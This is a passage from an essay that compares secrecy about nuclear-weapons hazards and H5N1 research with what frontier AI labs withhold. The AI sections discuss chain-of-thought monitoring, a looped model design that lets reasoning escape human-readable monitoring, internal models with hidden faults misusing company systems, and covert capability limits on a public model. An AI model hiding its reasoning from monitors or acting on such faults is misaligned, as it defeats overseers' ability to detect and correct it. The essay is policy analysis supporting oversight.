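Flight tests supported the objection. ACHRE recounts that the aircraft had detected Oak Ridge's releases at up to fifteen miles but lost track of Hanford's after two. Nobody could explain how scrubbers and longer cooling protected farmers without also explaining how to hide a plutonium plant from an aircraft. But if Soviet engineers had copied the controls, people living near Mayak would have breathed less iodine.

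The published pamphlet gave no specific numbers, so it was little use to the neighbors, who needed to know how much iodine was reaching their pastures but didn't need to know how a scrubber worked.

### Dose, place and time

The argument for disclosure is that people can usually protect themselves if they know how large the dose might be, where it will fall and when. This holds, at least in part, for most of the American cases.

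| Case | What people needed to know | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, 1944 | That water greatly reduces the safe amount of uranium | Some physics, to people already inside the project |
| Trinity, 1945 | To stay indoors and cover drinking water | Nothing about the bomb, if the Army had used its story about gas shells |
| Green Run, 1949 | To stay indoors while the plume passed | Possibly an intelligence method |
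| Nevada tests, 1950s | Where fallout was likely to land | That a test had taken place, which the flash had already shown |
| Columbia River, 1954 | Which stretches not to fish | That contamination was above a limit; exact figures might have revealed plutonium output |
| Bravo ash, 1954 | Which elements were most dangerous to the crew | Very little from the common fission products; more from the full list and proportions |

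Information about a hazard can't be separated from information about the weapon when the same number provides both. The share of Bravo's energy that came from fission determined how much fallout a similar bomb would spread over a city, but it was also a fact about how the bomb worked. Officials could have published a rounded dose for each distance, as the AEC eventually did, but Emanuel's calculation shows that even those doses contained some of the same information.

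It can also fail when someone combines several individually harmless facts, as Groves feared. Emanuel needed the AEC's doses, a wind speed from a magazine, news about a fishing boat and secret data from Soviet tests. An official who cleared any one of these for release could not have known what else Emanuel had. But any fact might be the last one someone needs, so this argument would justify withholding everything. Officials also have to ask how much a particular fact would add to what an adversary can already find out, and how much withholding it would harm people.

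Officials did not always tell the public about a hazard, even when they could describe it without revealing how to build the weapon. In September 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission's declassification staff recommended releasing general information about radiological warfare, the use of radioactive material as a poison without a nuclear explosion. They also recommended releasing its medical aspects, but keeping the specific materials and delivery methods secret. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the government seems to have adopted this approach. Yet between 1949 and 1952 the Army scattered about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum in 65 field tests at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and the public knew almost nothing about the tests until 1993.

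The Army's Chemical Corps, which ran the tests, had wanted to announce them. The area was full of uranium prospectors with Geiger counters, and one of them might have wandered onto contaminated ground. Defense officials rejected the proposal. A briefing for President Truman had warned of "an adverse public reaction" if people learned of the tests too early. Announcing that part of the proving ground was radioactive would not have revealed how to make a weapon.

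### The *Progressive* case

People can also use the skills that Medvedev and Lapp used to uncover hazards to uncover weapon designs. In the late 1970s, several Americans began researching nuclear weapons on their own. One of them, Dimitri Rotow, found sensitive weapons reports in the public part of the Los Alamos library. The reports were there because officials had declassified them by mistake.

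In March 1979 Howard Morland tried to publish an article explaining the hydrogen bomb in *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. The government went to court to stop him. Nuclear weapons information is automatically Restricted Data, so the law makes no obvious exception for someone who works it out independently. During the case, several newspapers printed a letter by another researcher, Charles Hansen, with many details about the bomb. De Geer recounts that the government then dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

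The case is awkward for supporters of open review. Lapp's estimates of lethal fallout gave people a reason to plan shelters and evacuations. An explanation of how the bomb works may inform debate about weapons policy, but it gives nobody a way to avoid harm. The government could not easily stop one kind of research without discouraging the other, because both begin with someone comparing public documents and asking what they imply.

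It is hard to say how much damage the article did. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, so the countries best able to build one did not need the article. The government's decision to sue also gave readers reason to think Morland was close to the truth.

### Bird flu in ferrets

In 2011 two research teams created a problem like the one over fallout. H5N1, a type of bird flu, is often fatal in people but does not spread easily between them. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin each made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka's team sent one to *Nature*.

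The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers that autumn. It recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone recreate the viruses. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board wanted people to know that H5N1 could start a pandemic, but did not want to help anyone cause one. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reported that the board also feared publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

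According to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, the advice was not binding, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both studies, agreed with it, and the journals held the papers back. Many scientists objected, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. The researchers presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012, and the WHO then advised publishing both papers in full.

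The researchers revised their papers, and the board met again in late March. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought neither paper would let someone do harm soon, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air.

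The majority had also come to believe that scientists who monitor flu in birds and other animals needed the details, because they could use the specific mutations to recognize a dangerous strain. A redacted paper would have warned of the danger without identifying the mutations to watch for. Kawaoka said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought a better understanding of the public health benefits had influenced the board. He had been able to explain how few changes the viruses already circulating would need. The majority also feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information and become less willing to cooperate.

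The six dissenters read the same revised paper and thought it would enable misuse in the near term, because Fouchier's viruses seemed as dangerous as the natural strain. They also doubted that knowing the mutations would help surveillance much. H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so looking for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a new strain before it spread.

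Outsiders could not fully check either view, since the board had met in private and received unpublished data and a classified briefing.

Critics thought the teams should have used stricter laboratory containment. The board found that both teams had worked under rigorous conditions and were regularly inspected. But it added that viruses with greatly altered properties might require different precautions, and recommended that qualified experts review the rules. Publication could help such a review by letting other biologists judge whether the precautions suited the virus. It could also increase the number of places where an accident could happen, as the board had first feared.

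Both sides wanted a way to share sensitive results with people who had "a legitimate need to know", but none existed yet. AI labs that withhold details of tests for dangerous capabilities face a similar problem. The board also thought officials should identify such risks early in a project rather than when a paper was ready to print. The health secretary accepted its recommendations on April 20, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

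### Review before the experiment

The government issued its first policy on overseeing this kind of research on March 29, 2012, the day the board's meeting began. It issued further policies in 2014, 2017 and 2024. In 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a virus or other biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread.

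The United States Government (2026) replaced all the earlier policies with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20. Agencies may not fund research that could seriously harm society if it aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. They may fund research that could have such an outcome, but only after a single national panel has reviewed it and confirmed that it is not banned. The ban does not cover privately funded work. It also does not cover research done purely on computers, unless that research involves a foreign entity of concern.

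Officials must now make the main decision before an experiment takes place, as the board had urged. If the experiment is never done, there is no paper to redact, but public health officials lose whatever it would have taught them. The American Society for Microbiology argued that the policy's broad categories would impede the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some scientists who favor tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion.

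Under the policy, research has the potential for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". In 2012, 18 board members reviewing a finished paper split two to one over how dangerous its viruses were. Reviewers will probably find it harder to agree about an experiment that nobody has done. Work suspended in 2025 must wait until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews.

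The public will see only part of this process. The national panel must name its members and report every year on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise security or business secrets. Research institutions must set up review groups of at least five people. The government encourages institutions to include local residents, who would be among the first exposed if a virus escaped, but they may require members to sign non-disclosure agreements.

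## Can reviewers with security clearances replace open review?

A local resident who signs a non-disclosure agreement to join a laboratory's review group can object to a dangerous experiment, but may not be free to tell the neighbors about it. Governments have often compromised between secrecy and open review in this way, letting a few outsiders see the secrets, judge the danger and tell the public what they can. Whether this protects anyone depends on who appoints the reviewers, what they may see, whether they may publish and who has to answer them. The main American arrangements for nuclear weapons work differ on all four points.

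| Reviewers | Who appoints them | What they may see | Whether they may publish | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Advisory Committee to the AEC, from 1947 | The president | Nearly all of the program | Not on secret matters | Nobody |
| The AEC's medical advisers, from 1947 | The AEC | What the AEC shows them | Not on secret matters | Nobody |
| Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946 to 1977 | Leaders of the House and Senate | Nearly all of the program | In public hearings, but without revealing secrets | The AEC, which needed the committee's support for new laws |
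| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, from 1989 | The president, with the Senate's consent | By law, whatever they need, though the Energy Department has sometimes refused | Yes, apart from classified details | The energy secretary, who must reply publicly but may reject the advice |

### Advisers and Congress

The General Advisory Committee, nine scientists whose first chairman was Oppenheimer, had excellent access to secret information but little power. In October 1949, all eight members present advised the United States against rushing to develop a hydrogen bomb. President Truman went ahead three months later. The committee's report stayed secret until the 1970s, so the public could not read its arguments before the Bravo test contaminated Rongelap.

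The AEC chose its own medical advisers and paid for much of the country's radiation research, so it was hard to find an expert with no ties to it. Even the National Academy of Sciences, a separate institution, drew on the same people. Its report on radiation and the thyroid stated that the subcommittee's members had acted as individuals, not as representatives of their organizations (National Academy of Sciences, 1966). The subcommittee's chairman, Shields Warren, had been the first director of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, and another member, Louis Hempelmann, had visited the Ratliff family after the Trinity test without mentioning any risk. These men knew the subject well, but they were poorly placed to question assumptions they had helped to make.

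The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, had more power. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could hold hearings and write legislation. Critics charged that it promoted the program instead of overseeing it. In 1949 its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, pressed Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee's influence grew with the program. Other members of Congress saw much less information, so they had little basis for challenging the committee.

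But the committee also held public hearings on fallout, and the one in 1959 exposed a hazard that the AEC had neglected. E. B. Lewis, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, had used published measurements of iodine-131 in milk from five parts of the country. According to the historian Jessee, Lewis calculated that children's thyroids had probably received 15 to 20 times the dose that adults' had. He did not need a clearance to do this. The committee then asked the AEC for a report on short-lived fallout, which Harold Knapp, a mathematician on the AEC's staff, finished in June 1960.

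### Harold Knapp and the milk of 1953

By the early 1950s, Hanford's scientists knew that iodine settles on grass and that cows pass it into their milk. Nobody applied this knowledge to the Nevada tests. AEC officials measured radiation from outside the body and assumed that iodine-131 decayed too quickly to matter. Regular monitoring of milk around the test site did not begin until 1958, when the United States paused testing.

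In 1962, after nuclear testing had resumed, Knapp tried to work out how much radioactive iodine children had received in the early 1950s. Nobody had measured iodine in milk then, but monitors had recorded outdoor radiation. For the 1962 tests he had both measurements from the same places, so he could calculate the ratio of iodine in milk to outdoor radiation and apply it to the old records.

Knapp (1963), in *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products*, used this formula for the dose to the thyroid in rads:

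dose = 0.000171 × L × T × f × I ÷ M

I is the initial level of iodine-131 in the milk, in picocuries (trillionths of a curie) per liter. L is the number of liters a person drinks each day, T is the number of days the level takes to halve, f is the share of the iodine that reaches the thyroid, and M is the weight of the thyroid in grams. Suppose the milk starts at 267,000 picocuries per liter and the level halves every five days. An infant who drinks a liter a day, with 30% of the iodine reaching a two-gram thyroid, receives about 34 rads. An adult's thyroid weighs about 20 grams, so the same milk would give an adult about a tenth of that dose.

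Knapp then estimated infant thyroid doses in St. George, Utah, where officials had told people to take cover after the Harry test of May 19, 1953. A day and a half after the explosion, a monitor in the area had recorded 16 milliroentgens per hour, which Knapp converted to about 27 at 24 hours. In 1962, each milliroentgen per hour at 24 hours had corresponded to an infant thyroid dose of 3.6 to 18 rads. Multiplying his figures gives about 97 to 486 rads, but his paper gives 76 to 380. His revised version of June 1963 gives 120 to 440.

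Even the low end of the revised range is 20 times the 6 roentgens that someone in St. George could have received from outside the body. The warning to take cover did not protect people from the larger danger, because iodine in milk peaked about four days after the fallout landed. Knapp also found that milk could contain thousands of picocuries per liter where outdoor radiation was too weak to distinguish from the natural background, so a monitor visiting such a farm could have reported nothing unusual.

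His estimate had obvious weaknesses. The ratio between milk and outdoor readings varied about fourfold among the places he relied on most, and he assumed the infant drank a liter of fresh local milk every day. In 1962 monitors had often reached family cows too late, or visited too few of them, to measure the highest levels.

Knapp's colleagues objected to more than these weaknesses. Gordon Dunning, deputy director of the AEC's safety division, sharply criticized the June paper, but Jessee finds that the likely public reaction seemed to worry him most. Dunning quoted a colleague's remark that the AEC had said for years that its operations were safe and "now it appears that this may not be so". He asked what the press and the public would say if someone on the staff would say that. His superior, Nathan Woodruff, endorsed Dunning's whole memo in *Comments on "Iodine-131 in Fresh Milk and Human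 Thyroids"* (Woodruff, 1963).

Knapp responded that somebody might want to "hang Gordon Dunning from a sour apple tree." By then Knapp was writing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization that worked for the Pentagon, so the AEC had less power over him. The distribution list of a letter by Knapp (1963) shows that the AEC had set up a special committee to review the dispute. Its chairman was Wright Langham, who had written the report on the plutonium injections.

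Knapp's report soon became public despite the objections. The Joint Committee printed it in the record of its August 1963 hearings, and *Nature* published a version in 1964. Outsiders had also estimated the doses in St. George. The St. Louis committee that collected baby teeth put the infant dose at 100 to 700 rads. Charles Mays, a scientist at the University of Utah, estimated 68 rads using a method he considered less reliable. The insider and the outsiders agreed that the doses had been large, and the Joint Committee, whatever its loyalties, gave them all a public hearing.

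Knapp had also proposed that the AEC list every dairy herd and family cow within 150 miles of the test site and tell owners when their milk might be contaminated. He wanted it to give university scientists more notice of tests so that they could calibrate their instruments. But the 1963 treaty ended atmospheric testing before these measures could protect many people.

Congress ordered a national study of iodine-131 doses in 1982, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-180*, and the National Cancer Institute published it fifteen years later. The study estimated doses for every county in the continental United States. The average was about 2 rads per person, but children who drank milk in places with heavy fallout received far more. Jessee used the institute's online calculator for a boy born in July 1950 in Gallatin County, Montana, who drank one to three glasses of milk a day.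 It estimated a dose of 10 to 190 rads. At the average estimate of 30 rads, his chance of developing thyroid cancer from 2012 onward was about 3 in 1,000. The institute could confirm that milk had exposed children across the country, but it lacked measurements that nobody had taken in 1953.

### A watchdog for the weapons plants

After Congress broke up the AEC, the weapons plants passed to the agency that became the Department of Energy, which ran them, judged their safety, and controlled research on whether the work made employees ill. In the 1960s the AEC had hired Thomas Mancuso of the University of Pittsburgh to study deaths among nuclear workers. When his team's early and disputed results suggested that radiation caused more cancer than experts believed, officials ended his contract and moved the research to the government's own laboratories.

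The Chernobyl accident made this arrangement harder to defend. The department asked the National Academies to examine its weapons reactors. In 1987, a committee chaired by Richard Meserve, a lawyer with a doctorate in physics, reported that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety problems, and recommended independent oversight. A second report in 1989 criticized safety management across the weapons complex.

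Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988. The Board advises the energy secretary as both "operator and regulator" of the plants, according to the law quoted in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an Energy Department presentation (Sosson, 2026). Congress therefore left the AEC's conflict of interest in place but added an independent adviser.

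The Board is meant to have five experts in nuclear safety, with no more than three from one party. It has its own technical staff, including inspectors based at major sites, and it takes reports of safety problems from workers and the public. It can't fine a contractor or close a plant. Weapons Complex Monitor, a trade newsletter, notes that the department need not follow the Board's recommendations. But a secretary who rejects one must do so publicly, so the Board can make a danger politically damaging to ignore.

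In 2009, for example, the Board recommended urgent work on the main plutonium building at Los Alamos. By the department's own analysis, an earthquake followed by a fire there could expose members of the public to more than 100 times the dose in its safety guideline. The department accepted the recommendation and has since strengthened the building and reduced the amount of material that could burn. The Board could explain the danger without publishing anything about how to make a bomb.

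GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that earlier assessments had found the board becoming less effective, largely because its members got along badly. The board has since fixed most of the problems those assessments identified.

A more basic weakness is that the Board depends on the department for access. In May 2018 the department issued an order that let officials withhold documents they considered preliminary, excluded many lower-hazard facilities, and defined the public that the Board protects as people outside a site's boundary. That definition would have left out workers, who are closest to the plutonium. The Board objected, and in December 2019 Congress strengthened the Board's right to prompt access and confirmed that its work covers employees.

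The same law barred members from staying past the end of their terms in most cases, which later helped empty the Board. It lost its quorum of three in February 2025, when Joyce Connery retired. The rules would have let Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, stay on to preserve a quorum, but the Board no longer had one. He left that October, and Patricia Lee became the only member, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). After a year without a quorum, the Board could no longer issue the formal recommendations that require a public answer. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington State, quoted GAO's warning that the Board would then be able to offer "only nonbinding advice". The Board's technical staff have kept inspecting, and Summers authorized senior officials to keep demanding reports from the department.

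The dispute over access has also returned. In the summer of 2026, the Board's chair wrote to Congress that the department had refused it several kinds of information, including unredacted reports from top officials, schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*). Without the schedules, an inspector can't choose which operations to watch. A clearance doesn't solve the access problem, because a cleared reviewer must also have a need-to-know, which the agency under review can in practice deny.

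The Board has no authority over civilian reactors, even those that the department oversees. In January 2026 NPR reported that the department had rewritten its safety orders for a program of experimental reactors and shared them with the companies building them, but not with the public. Until outside engineers had copies, they could not compare the new requirements with the old ones or judge the companies' work against them.

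### Fewer secrets, or more reviewers?

The government can also reduce the need for cleared reviewers by keeping fewer secrets. In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced the largest declassification in her department's history, which began what became known as the Openness Initiative. She also promised to release what the department knew about radiation experiments on people.

Some of the newly public figures had practical uses. At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, workers had used mercury to process lithium for hydrogen bombs, and about 750,000 pounds of mercury had escaped, much of it into a nearby creek. According to a Department of Energy guide (1997), the department declassified figures for the plant's remaining stocks of mercury and lithium so that people could assess the contamination more precisely. The department also published the amount of plutonium at each site, which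 neighbors could use to judge the hazard.

Declassification alone did not make the records usable. The department held 3.2 million cubic feet of them, most of them unclassified, but *Responsible Openness* (1997) found that many unclassified documents were effectively unavailable because the department could not find them. The report came from the Openness Advisory Panel, chaired by Meserve, who had also led the 1987 reactor study. The panel praised the progress since 1993 but warned of an "entrenched culture of secrecy" and noted that Congress had cut funding for openness. It also wanted Congress to change the law so that information about nuclear weapons would be secret only if an official decided to classify it, but Congress has not done so.

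The panel wanted some information kept secret. It pointed out that the oldest bomb designs may be the most useful to a country building its first weapon, so their age is no reason to publish them. Congress shared that worry, and in 1998 and 1999 it ordered new checks for weapons data in records awaiting release and in some that were already public. These checks slowed declassification.

The department's openness program also included citizens' advisory boards at its contaminated sites. The Hanford board was more than thirty years old when the department reorganized it in August 2026. The Department of Energy's *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026) presents the reorganization as a way to involve the people who live closest and to match the boards at other sites. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford*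 (2026) reported that the department had acted unilaterally. Board members need no clearance to discuss contaminated groundwater, but they may be less willing to criticize the cleanup if the White House chooses them.

### The next secret release

In 1995 ACHRE asked whether there could be another Green Run and answered with a qualified yes. Environmental laws applied to secret programs, but an agency could carry out its environmental review partly or wholly in secret, without notifying the public or asking for comments. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was supposed to check such reviews but had kept no records of them. ACHRE wanted an independent panel to examine any planned release that involved secrecy, and it wanted the EPA to keep permanent records and report to Congress.

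The Clinton administration rejected the panel in March 1997. It argued in the Human Radiation Interagency Working Group's *Protecting Future Human Subjects* that secret releases were extremely rare, that a new body would add bureaucracy, and that it would be difficult or impossible to give a panel enforcement powers like the EPA's. It did agree that the EPA should keep a permanent file of its classified reviews, and would give Congress information on request.

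That choice has some merit. The EPA does not build weapons, so it is better placed to judge a release than the AEC was. It can also enforce the law, which an advisory panel could not. But its leaders serve the same president as the people planning the release, and members of Congress have to know enough to ask for the file.

ACHRE had similarly proposed that a panel of cleared experts and citizens from outside government approve secret research on people. The administration instead proposed that each project's review board include at least one member from outside the government. Any member who objected could appeal to the head of the agency and, if necessary, to the president's science adviser. The administration also told agencies to disclose each year how many secret human studies they had undertaken and how many people had taken part. It promised no count of secret environmental releases,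 although a yearly total would not reveal where the releases happened or why.

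## What do frontier AI labs keep confidential, and why?

Frontier AI labs can keep information secret without a classification order by declining to publish it and by using contracts that bar employees and partners from disclosing it. They do this to protect their models from theft and their methods from competitors, to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it, to protect users' privacy, and to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

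| Kept from | What labs may withhold | Usual reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Other staff | The model files, new training methods, projects they do not work on | Theft, competition |
| Outside evaluators | Training data and methods, some unreleased models, users' conversations | Theft, competition, privacy |
| Governments | Whatever no law requires and the company has not volunteered | Competition, liability |
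| The public | Unreleased models, dangerous test questions and answers, incidents during testing | Misuse, competition, reputation |

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers give safety-critical information to governments and rival developers, who would decide how to respond, and key parts of it to independent experts, who would advise both. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A competitor may therefore learn of a danger before the public does.

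Governments would be at a disadvantage even if they could demand every document. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers learn things earlier, and that some of their knowledge is tacit and would be hard to write down for a regulator.

### Protecting the weights

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. By 2025 training a leading model could cost nearly $1 billion, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). Anyone who steals the weights avoids that cost and can try to remove the model's safeguards. Attackers have already targeted labs. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how its researchers design models. The next year OpenAI said that a group apparently linked to China had posed as a ChatGPT user and sent phishing emails to OpenAI staff (Fiegerman, *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to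 phish its employees*, 2024).

In 2024 RAND, which drew up the first plan for Project Sunshine's bone samples, defined five security levels for AI labs based on which attackers each level should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 adds organized criminals and dishonest insiders. Level 4 should withstand most operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should withstand even their highest-priority operations. AI Frontiers compares level 5 with the protection of nuclear weapons, and notes that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with level 2. It argues that level 5 would cost more than any single company could afford, slow down research and put off engineers used to an open culture.

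RAND also recommended that labs give fewer people access to the weights because, as Groves argued, each additional person is another possible leak. But a lab can keep its weights secret and still publish what the model did in testing, since nobody can rebuild a model from a description of its misbehavior. Fear of theft is a better reason for withholding training methods, which a competitor could copy, than for withholding test results.

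OpenAI has restricted what its employees know about such methods. In July 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing unnamed people close to the company, reported that OpenAI had tightened access to sensitive information and the vetting of staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that the changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that January. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training one model on the output of another.

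While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, code-named Strawberry, employees could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project, according to The Decoder. Staff called this "information tenting". People had to be "read in", a phrase from intelligence work, and City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. No public evidence shows that tenting hid a hazard. But o1 was an early example of a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a safety researcher without access to the project could not have asked what new dangers that created.

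### What employees know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that the information he would get by joining a lab would be about as useful to him as learning now everything he would otherwise learn over the next two and a half months. Lab employees he asked gave similar answers. He estimates that, despite compartmentalization, a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't.

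Shlegeris thinks the most important thing insiders know is how labs train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how they fix it. He considers secret advances in model design less important for safety, partly because developers of openly available models reveal much about how training works.

His estimate is a guess, and it describes someone who talks to lab researchers all the time. A state legislator or a police department would be much further behind. He also expects the gap to grow if one lab pulls far ahead, because that lab would have less reason to release its best models quickly. Two months' notice would matter more if AI progress sped up.

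Labs also leave some of their safety research unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* collects conflicting accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research on existential risk, while his former colleague Steven Adler recalled resistance to publishing such work. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Anthropic researchers said they were generally free to publish but had to weigh the time publishing took.

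Lack of time probably explains much of this, since writing a good paper takes weeks. But one former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work about a problem without a solution. If that is right, outsiders are least likely to hear about the dangers a lab does not know how to fix, which are the ones they could help with most.

### Models in use before outsiders know about them

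Labs can start using a model internally months before they release it. OpenAI finished the main stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing it. Shlegeris says the company kept o1 secret for about ten months, until September 2024. Shortly before o1 came out, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* that OpenAI had shown the model to federal officials and was using it to develop its next model.

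Some delay before release is useful because it gives labs time to test a model, but the model can cause harm during that time. AI Frontiers notes that internal models increasingly have access to a company's code and training systems. A model with a hidden fault could misuse the company's computers or pass the fault on to its successor.

Competition has shortened the wait for many models to be released, and labs sometimes publish results before a release. Anthropic released test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally. But a lab whose models speed up its own research has a reason to keep the best one to itself, since selling access would help its competitors catch up. California now requires large developers to send state officials regular reports on the risks of internal use, but the public does not automatically see these reports.

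### Test scores without the tests

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The cards describe tests for dangerous skills but omit many details. A good question about making a biological weapon might ask how to get past a step where amateurs usually fail, so publishing the correct answer would teach readers how to do it. Publishing the questions could also spoil the test, because they might end up in the next model's training data.

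Suppose a system card reports that a model answered 60% of 50 biology questions correctly. A reader can work out the margin of error from the sample size:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

The true score is probably within about 14 percentage points of 60%. But readers who cannot see the questions cannot tell whether they were difficult, whether the answer key was right, or whether someone who knew the answers could make anything. They also cannot tell how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

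OpenAI published multiple-choice biology tests for its o1-preview model, but according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an independent analyst could not tell from them whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either. Even full access may not settle such questions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against biological weapons before it had determined whether the model needed them.

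Labs also withhold details of cyber tests because a description of how a model broke into a system may help someone else do it. They can often publish the details later, since a software flaw loses most of its usefulness to attackers once people have installed the fix, but no equivalent fix makes a dangerous biological method safe to publish.

The risk of misuse can't explain why a lab publishes a system card late or not at all. Transformer reports that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. In those weeks, outsiders did not know whether Google had done any safety testing, though a card with only test names and scores would have shown this.

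A lab can also conceal a limit it has placed on a public model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic covertly made the model less useful for AI research. Researchers accused the company of "secret sabotage", and it reversed the policy within about a day of the model's release. While the limits were in place, an outside researcher who got a poor result could not tell whether the model lacked an ability or Anthropic had restricted it.

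### OpenAI's exit agreements

Former employees can warn the public about a hazard without their employer's approval, but until 2024 OpenAI restricted what they could say. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose company equity they had already earned.

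Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family most of its wealth. After the report, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism unless the agreement bound both sides.

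OpenAI had good reason to stop former employees from revealing its training methods, but an ordinary confidentiality agreement would have done that. The ban on criticism also prohibited former employees from arguing, entirely from public information, that the company was careless. The ban protected OpenAI's reputation, and because staff could not mention the agreement, outsiders did not know that former employees might have had to stay silent to keep their shares.

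### How Astra reasons

In September 2026, just before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, The Information reported that the company had changed how the model reasons. Many models write out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read this text, or have another model read it, to catch a plan to cheat or break a rule.

A standard model runs its layers of calculation once for each piece of text it writes. A "looped" model runs some of those layers several times before writing the next piece. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that studies have found looped models can match a standard model's performance with 50% to 90% less computing. Looping also lets the model do more of its reasoning without leaving text that people can read.

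How much more depends on the design. If a model has L layers and runs k of them r times, each piece of text gets this many steps of calculation:

steps = L + k × (r − 1)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the company had limited its use of repeated layers so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. That description might fit either of two hypothetical 100-layer models: one that runs 10 of its layers twice, for a total of 110 steps, and one that runs 20 layers five times, for a total of 180. The step count is also only a rough guide to how much reasoning is hidden.

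According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers objected that The Information had frightened people unduly, and Pachocki promised to share more about the design later. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that OpenAI disputed the story. According to the company, Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but this was not intentional. Pachocki also expected monitoring to get harder over time for reasons unrelated to the design.

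Once Astra was public, anyone could see that it wrote less, but without knowing the design they could not tell how much of the reduction came from looping. OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep the design confidential. The design makes a model cheaper to run, and competitors cannot train on reasoning that the model never writes down. OpenAI could still have answered the main safety question by publishing how often a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning catches deliberate misbehavior, and the same figure for an earlier model.

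Adler and Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, were among the critics. Adler wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kokotajlo worried that other companies would go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged Pachocki to lead work on a common standard. Under the old exit terms, comments like these could have put a former employee's shares at risk.

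### The false police tip

A lab can't disclose something it has not noticed. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, include this problem among four ways in which companies can obstruct knowledge of a risk:

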